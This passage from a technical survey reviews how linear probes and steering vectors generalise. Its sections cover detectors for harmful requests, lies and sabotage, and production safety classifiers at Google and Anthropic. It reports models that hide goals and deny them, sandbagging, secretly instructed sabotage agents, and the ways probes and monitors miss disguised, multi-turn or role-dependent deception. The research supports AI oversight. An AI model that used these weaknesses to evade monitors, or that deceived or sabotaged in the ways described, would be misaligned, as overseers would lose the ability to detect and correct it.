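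A failed intervention is ambiguous too. The model may not use the feature, it may have a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may have undone the change. Finlayson and colleagues saw signs of the last possibility when they inserted artificial activations, which behaved more like natural ones with each further layer. An intervention can also fail because it is too weak. Gupta and colleagues ruled this out in their test of the time of day by showing that a change of the same size in another direction moved the predicted hour, while a change along the ring had no effect.

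## Tests of linear probes on new data

Most probes score well on unseen examples from their own training dataset, but they can do this by relying on a shortcut. For example, if the harmful requests are mostly questions and the harmless ones are mostly instructions, a probe can score well just by recognising questions. Out-of-distribution tests use data in which the concept is still present but the shortcut no longer works.

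Probes often do much worse on the new data. There are three main explanations, and they call for different remedies:

- In a spurious correlation, the probe reads something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data. A better direction may exist, and better data could reveal it.
- A concept may have several directions, so that a probe for one kind of deception misses the others. Covering them takes several probes, or one probe trained on all the kinds.
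- A direction may change its meaning, so that a high reading goes with true statements in one conversation and false ones in another. More data of the original kind won't fix this.

Training a new probe on the new data shows whether a linear probe can detect the concept there. If it can, and a single direction works on both datasets, the original probe probably relied on a spurious correlation.

The choice of metric also matters. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. If the probe's outputs on the new data all shift down by the same amount, accuracy can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same.

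### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a common method for detecting harmful requests. They recorded the activation at the last token of each request in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen requests from the same datasets.

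Probe accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on a new set of harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points on two new sets of harmful requests. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark that contains only harmful requests. The same probe labelled about 90% of the new harmless requests correctly, which suggests that it called almost anything unfamiliar harmless rather than reversing the two groups. Accuracy alone can't show whether the probe still scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones and only its threshold was wrong.

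The team then looked for the patterns behind the high scores. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the familiar data. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, reached 94–98%. So the original task was easy to solve without any representation of harm.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. They also flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Evidently, both sentence form and individual words could lead the probes to label a harmless request as harmful.

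Another experiment is less convincing. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites in a different style, the probes labelled 83–100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that sentence form had caused the false alarms. But the probes tended to label unfamiliar text harmless anyway, so almost any change of style might have had the same effect.

The probes relied on a spurious correlation in their training data, where harmful and harmless requests came from different sources and differed in style. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the answers were right 96–100% of the time, so the models could make a distinction that the probes missed. A small non-linear network used in place of the linear classifier also labelled most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. The study therefore discredits this training method, which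 was common in research, but not every probe for harmful requests.

### Truth and negation

Probes for truth are known to have trouble with negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied this problem in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

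From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement higher than nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds.

A reversal this complete means that the early probes detected something closely related to truth. It could be whether the city and the country belong together, since they do exactly when a plain statement about them is true or a negated one is false.

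A simplified model shows how the reversal fades. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the part of the activation related to truth is

t·g·u + t·p·q·v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions and g and q are their strengths. The direction u represents truth itself. The direction v represents the product t·p, which is +1 when the city and country belong together. A mean difference computed from plain statements points along gu + qv, and its reading is

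t(g² + p·q²).

For plain statements, this is t(g² + q²), which always has the right sign. For negated statements, it is t(g² − q²), which has the wrong sign whenever q is larger than g.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the general truth direction explained about 0.1 of it and the negation-dependent direction about 0.38. If we use these shares for g² and q², the reading is 0.48t for plain statements and −0.28t for negated ones. At layer 12, each direction explained about a third, so the reading for negated statements would be close to zero. In later layers, the general direction dominated.

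The probe's failure at early layers therefore comes from a spurious correlation, but adding negated statements to the training set might not fix it there. A statement's truth is the exclusive or (XOR) of whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains "not", so a linear probe can't detect it until the model has combined those two features.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that probes' failures on new data are due more to the model than to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on negated statements. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. In the more capable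 models, the type of probe made little difference.

The trend is encouraging, but success only required an AUROC above 0.5. The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. In the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues probed layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance. A later layer might have given better results.

### Truth across different tasks

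Truth probes also do poorly when the new data require a different kind of reasoning. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. So the model did represent the truth of the longer statements linearly, but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. This is probably because the two-city statements can be judged by checking each city separately, without counting.

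Some directions transferred between very different subjects. A probe trained on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities. But a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. The researchers didn't check the models' own answers to these problems, so the models may have been unable to distinguish correct results from wrong ones.

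Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best probe direction almost perpendicular to the best direction for the statement alone. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so the main difference was whether the prompt asked for a judgement. At some layers, probes trained on statements alone did much worse when the question was added.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can predict if a model's own answer is correct. The probes were trained on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They transferred well between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but usually did much worse on less similar ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions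 tended to transfer better to each other's tasks.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for many of these pairs. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be considerable overlap. Probe directions also depend on what else varies in the training data, so two probes can differ even if the model stores the concept in the same place.

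The experiments with mixed data are better evidence for several directions. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions also did worse than that probe. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the probes trained on individual tasks. This is possible if the directions are nearly perpendicular, because a probe along their sum can respond to each of them. One linear probe can therefore work on several known tasks, but Azizian and colleagues give little reason to expect it to work on a new one.

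### Several kinds of deception

Deception covers an even wider range of behaviour, from bluffing in a game to hiding a mistake from a user. A common way to build a deception probe is to give the model the same factual statement twice, once with instructions in the system prompt to be honest and once with instructions to be dishonest. The probe is trained to distinguish the two sets of activations. Leaving out the last few tokens of the statement makes it harder for the probe to rely on whether the statement is true.

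Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and dishonest prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of layer, factual statements and tokens together explained less than 6%. Prompt wording explained a similar share in Llama 3.3 70B. The team then compared different prompts on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses.

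| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain over standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which the prompt pressures the model into lying about facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, worse than guessing. A probe built from prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

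These figures overstate the gain a developer could expect from matching a probe to a kind of deception. The team tried all the prompts for different kinds of deception on each dataset and reported the best result, so some of the 0.108 gain is luck. But in experiments on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception often beat the standard probe. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes for those.

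Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Linear probes can therefore separate deceptive from honest responses within each dataset, but they may do so using shortcuts specific to that dataset, so the result doesn't establish that each kind of deception has its own direction.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether the original training data could yield a better probe. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on responses that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging). An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on one insider-trading dataset and 0.606 on sandbagging.

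The researchers then split the role-playing activations into 100 principal components and used labelled examples from the new data to choose a small set that would transfer. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-playing. With about 15 components, these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new data. For each new task, the role-playing data therefore contained a direction that worked, but ordinary training had found a different one. This suggests that the original probe relied on a spurious correlation. The best components differed from task to task, so the search didn't find one direction for all deception.

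Developers usually have no labelled examples of the deception that matters, so a more practical version of the method used a language model to compare the examples at each end of every component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Limiting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset, so the method is promising but has had little testing.

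### A larger and more varied training set

The best evidence that probes can generalise comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including games, false reports about tool use, and answers given under pressure to lie. They labelled only whether the model's last reply contained a falsehood that contradicted something it had reason to believe, and did not judge intent.

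Most of the examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply may be "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. This is another XOR, so neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the earlier answer is enough on its own to identify a lie.

On new conversations, the researchers could add a similar question and compute a contrast score:

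score after "Yes" − score after "No".

If the subject or style of a conversation raises both scores equally, the effect cancels out. The follow-up question also makes new data look more like the training data, which may partly explain the probes' success.

The main test used long runs of AI agents working on computer tasks. In some runs, the researchers had secretly instructed the agent to carry out a harmful side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two benchmarks of such sabotage. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger when the threshold allowed only 1% of innocent steps to trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model.

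The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because the agent's activations reflect its secret instructions, while the text monitors saw neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning. However, a probe that detected only secret instructions would have raised false alarms on the steps before the agent began its side task, which counted as innocent. The agents in this experiment were following orders, and an agent that develops a harmful goal by itself might have different activations.

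Hollinsworth and colleagues tested linear probes and more expressive ones, including a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once. On most of the larger models, all the probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where averaged linear probes scored 0.89 and the two types that combine information across tokens and layers scored 0.98. Performance kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset. Varied data therefore seems to matter on all the larger models, while a more expressive probe matters a great deal on only some of them. Every type of probe did much worse on the smallest models.

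Another experiment used eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden goals and deny them. The probes had to distinguish these lies from honest denials of goals the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. A simpler method did about as well. Asking whether the model had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the transformer probe.

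One of these models had a hidden goal only when its system prompt identified the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-customer role doesn't represent the goal as its own, so its denial isn't the kind of lie the probe detects. An auditor's probe may therefore miss harmful behaviour that belongs to a role the model isn't currently playing.

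### Readings that reverse during a conversation

In most of the tests above, the new data contain different statements or tasks. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, instead kept the questions the same and changed the conversation before them. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and paired each with both answers. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate factual from non-factual answers.

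They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is the other one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the probe has the answers in the wrong order.

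Before the questions, the team first added a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two deliberately wrong answers. The probe for factual answers then scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. These probes may only ever have detected which answer the situation called for, not whether it was factual. That answer is usually the factual one, because developers train models to answer factually.

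To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained new probes on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, keeping the factual labels the same in both cases. The probes therefore had to separate facts from falsehoods even when the model was told to give wrong answers. The researchers then ran two longer conversations through Gemma 3 27B. One was a published discussion of whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

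The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. But for questions about the topic under discussion, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin became negative, meaning that by the end the probe gave higher scores to answers it had rated as non-factual at the start. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

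The model's answers changed along with the readings. Accuracy on the consciousness questions fell from 86% to 36%, counting a denial of experience as correct, and accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. On general factual questions, it fell only from 99% to 95%. The reversal was therefore specific to the topic of the conversation, rather than a sign that the model had lost its general knowledge or that the probe had stopped working altogether.

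Further tests suggest that the reversals depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they aren't, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories about similar subjects had much less effect when the model presented them as fiction. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

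This result has two possible explanations. The direction's meaning may really change from "factual" to "non-factual" for the topic in question. Or the direction may always represent something like "what the character speaking now would assert", which matches the facts only while the model is playing a reliable assistant. In that case, the direction's meaning stayed the same and the researchers mislabeled it. The debate results fit the second explanation well, but the experiments can't settle the question. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and didn't establish whether what the probe measures affects the model's answers.

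Either way, a lie detector that works at the start of a conversation may be wrong later on. The contrast score from *Telling FIBS* wouldn't prevent this, because subtracting one score from another removes a shift that affects both but doesn't correct a reversal. Training on varied conversations might help, but the opposite-day examples show that training on one kind of reversal doesn't protect a probe against others.

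### Probes in production

Developers have two strong reasons to use probes despite these failures. First, a probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes its activations, while having a second language model read every conversation can be expensive. Second, models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and argues that monitoring activations directly is becoming more urgent.

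Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, in which the harmful request appeared alongside a huge amount of ordinary computer code. A standard linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests.

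Averaging explains most of this failure. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 200 belong to the attack. If the attack tokens each score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as for harmless code. The probe can therefore miss the attack even if its direction is good.

One remedy is to use the highest score from any part of the prompt. The table compares four of the detectors Kramár and colleagues tested. The "linear, highest moving average" probe uses the same kind of direction as the simple-average probe, but takes the highest moving average over recent tokens. The probe the team selected for further tests passes each activation through a small non-linear network, then finds the ten-token window with the highest weighted average.

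| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected non-linear probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Taking the maximum score let the linear probe detect long attacks but caused false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts, far too many for a widely used product. A long prompt contains many harmless passages, and any one of them might score highly. The selected probe mostly avoids both the missed long attacks and the false alarms. It still missed many attacks spread over several turns, and over 40% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised inside a story.

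Training data mattered here too. The team included harmless questions about security that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. These examples address the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in probes trained on mismatched datasets. Training on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The best results came from a system in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower estimated error than Flash alone, although both estimates were very uncertain, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

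Anthropic uses a similar combination to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that reads the activations from all layers as the model writes its response. Training it is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, even if only the end is harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings intermediate scores.

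The team first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes. It then weights the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the averaged score. The positions that look most harmful therefore count most. In a harmful conversation, the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless one, a single confident false alarm costs a lot.

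The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by people whose work hadn't appeared in the training data. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers.

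Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% to the text classifier. The system then weights the two scores almost equally to reach a decision. It flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

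This is a much harder test than a fixed dataset, because the participants could change their approach after each failure. But the result reflects the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so it can't be credited to the probe alone. Conversations that the probe scores as harmless never reach the text classifier, so the classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but can't catch attacks that the probe misses.

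## Comparisons of detecting a concept with changing it

A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies a concept, but a steering vector has to change the model's behaviour. Steering methods often reuse a probe's direction anyway, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Probes can fail on new data, but the mismatch between detecting and steering appears even on data where the probe works very well.

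### Why the best probe points elsewhere

Let Δμ be the mean difference. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary among examples of the same class and which components vary together. If the activations in each class form a bell-shaped cloud with the same Σ, the direction with the highest possible AUROC is Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the probe rely less on directions in which examples of the same class already differ a lot.

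Suppose an activation has two components. The first depends on whether a review is positive and on how long it is, and the second depends only on its length. Positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both components have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The discriminant is then

w = (1/0.19)·(1, −0.9).

The probe's AUROC depends only on its direction, and (1, −0.9) points 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Along the mean difference, the class averages are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The probe subtracts most of the variation due to length, which reduces the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.44. The class averages are still 1 apart, so the AUROC rises to 0.95.

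Steering along (1, −0.9) lowers the second component by 0.9 for every unit that it raises the first, although the classes don't differ in their average second component. If the average negative review is at (0, 0), the average positive one is at (1, 0), and adding the mean difference to the first gives the second. Adding (1, −0.9) instead moves the activation farther, to (1, −0.9). Among positive reviews with a first component of 1, the second component averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the steered activation is about two standard deviations below that average.

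This problem would not show up in the probe's own score, which rises by 1.81 after steering along (1, −0.9), more than the natural difference of 1 between the classes.

A probe's weights contain both the signal and corrections for noise. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ removes the corrections. Here, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker use this relationship, which comes from brain imaging, to explain why a good probe may steer badly. The relationship doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers well, because the model may not use everything that differs between the classes.

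### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, early 2025) is the earlier benchmark for comparing detecting a concept with changing it. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested 500 concepts in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took the concepts from automatically written labels for SAE entries and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

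For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added a steering vector. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

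| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen by detection performance | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had more than twice the steering score. Choosing SAE entries by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, which is further evidence that better detection needn't improve steering. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together, did much better at steering than the probe or the mean difference, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

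A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on the detection test, so a direction could also score well just by tracking a concept's typical vocabulary.

Later work has improved the SAE results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose entries by an output score, which measures each entry's effect on what the model writes. This nearly tripled the SAE steering score on the larger Gemma model. SAEs became the best activation-based method at one of the two layers and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the other. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on AxBench. The original SAE scores therefore partly reflected how the researchers had picked the entries, which supports the distinction between detecting and steering.

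*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors trained to make the model predict text about a concept were better at detecting it than vectors trained on preferences between responses. The paper also suggests that prompting had an advantage partly because trained methods, unlike prompting, had to work on unfamiliar data. For concepts related to mathematics, the training instructions came from mathematics datasets, but the test instructions were general.

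### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

AxBench compared a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous family between the discriminant and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction is close to the discriminant. As λ grows, the correction for covariance matters less and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example with reviews, w_λ points along (1 + λ, −0.9):

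| λ | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC | Change in length component per unit of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42° | 0.95 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 24° | 0.87 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 5° | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| ∞ | 0° | 0.76 | 0 |

For a real model, λ = 0 isn't the best choice for probing, because researchers have to estimate Σ for thousands of dimensions from a limited number of examples, and the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the example, τ is 1.

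One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to a question over the best false one. For sentiment, the model received the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the shift from eight negative words, such as "terrible", to eight positive ones.

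A direction can seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, the researchers measured how much steering with each direction changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They then compared the directions with each one's strength set to produce the same small side effect on these sentences.

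In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ close to τ and an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which made 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had hardly any effect. The pattern is very consistent across these models, although the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of the 59 cases, and neighbouring layers of one model aren't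 independent tests.

A simple calculation explains most of the probe directions' weaker effect. If only the part of the push along Δμ changes the behaviour, the effect should be proportional to the push's strength multiplied by the cosine between the steering direction and Δμ. For the probe directions, that cosine was only 0.25–0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3–1.5 times as strong. This prediction correctly placed the best steering directions in all six cases, though it underestimated many of the effects in Gemma.

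### Where steering works best is less certain

The mean difference isn't always the best steering direction. One sentiment experiment trained directions on up to 120 words of each review but steered on prompts that contained only the first 24. A direction between the two ends had an effect 27–56% larger than the mean difference, and the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. With the same short prompts for training and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ now had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect.

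Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding a vector. With rotation, an intermediate direction did better than the mean difference on truthfulness, by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. However, their method rotated some activations more than others. With the intermediate direction, it acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences in both models, so the result may be partly due to a larger intervention. The evidence that the best probe is a poor choice for steering is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

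The gap also depends on the concept. In another experiment, the researchers steered the models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. On the models' uncertain errors (wrong answers that they rarely repeated when asked again), the probe for questions without a correct answer steered 73–100% as strongly as the mean difference.

A probe can also help by deciding when to steer, even if it isn't used as the steering vector. In Qwen, steering only the questions flagged by the probe kept 84% of the extra "I don't know" answers that steering every question produced on uncertain errors. It led to only 29% as many "I don't know" answers on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The benefit was smaller in the other models. In Llama, the method kept only 65% of the extra "I don't know" answers on uncertain errors, and in Gemma, steering every question had lost very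 few correct answers anyway.

### Moving directions between models

If probing and steering use different directions, a concept might also transfer between models better for one than for the other. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so they mapped it from the first model to the second. A probe takes an activation as input, so they mapped the second model's activations back to the first model and applied the first model's probe to them.

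The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the performance of the receiving model's own probes, measured by how far AUROC exceeded 0.5. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

These percentages measure different things, and AUROC can change only slightly near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC into the distance between the two classes, the probes kept only 65–79% of that distance and did better than the steering vectors in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted texts about the two concepts worse than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. Under the rules the researchers had set in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The results suggest that probes transfer more reliably than steering vectors, but they cover only three models, so they are weak evidence that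 models are more alike in how they represent a concept than in how they use it.

One transfer also shows that the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to how similarly they steer. The "I don't know" vector from Qwen had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own vector, so it pointed partly the opposite way. It still produced 40% of the effect of Gemma's own vector on uncertain errors, far more than a random vector did. The same limit applies to work such as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), whose central measure is the cosine between a direction that detects made-up entities and one that controls refusal. A low cosine shows that the directions differ, but measuring how differently they steer requires an intervention.

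### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The covariance argument covers the activations but not what later layers do with them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) instead measures a concept in the model's output, as the total probability of a chosen set of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

Let pᵢ be the probability of token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the model's scores for the tokens by approximately x = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then changes each probability by about

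pᵢ(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ.

A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) = Cov(r, x) = SD(x) · SD(r) · Corr(r, x).

The covariance, standard deviations and correlation all weight each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva name the three factors as follows:

- Capacity, SD(x), is how much the vector changes the scores of likely tokens relative to one another.
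- Responsiveness, SD(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is small when the concept is either very unlikely or almost certain.
- Alignment, Corr(r, x), is how well the scores that rise match the concept's tokens.

Suppose the next word is "good" with probability 0.2, "bad" with probability 0.3 and "the" with probability 0.5. A vector raises the score of "good" by 1 and lowers the score of "bad" by 1. For the concept "good", the capacity is 0.7, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 0.79, so their product is 0.22. Adding a tenth of the vector therefore raises the probability of "good" by about 0.022. A vector that raised only the score of "bad" would have negative alignment and make "good" less likely, even though the score of "good" would stay the same.

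### Which directions affect the output

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the output was sensitive to very few directions at a time. The effective number of directions is k when the output is equally sensitive to k directions and insensitive to the rest. Its median ranged from 23 to 47 across the models, which is 0.7–1.2% of the dimensions of the residual stream.

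Part of this concentration comes from the measure. If only two next tokens were at all likely, a single direction would account for all the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities, however large the model was. The sensitive directions also change with the context, so the other 99% of dimensions can matter in other contexts.

The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were almost perpendicular. In later layers they were more similar, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When the researchers used the best direction from one context in a second context, it kept less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

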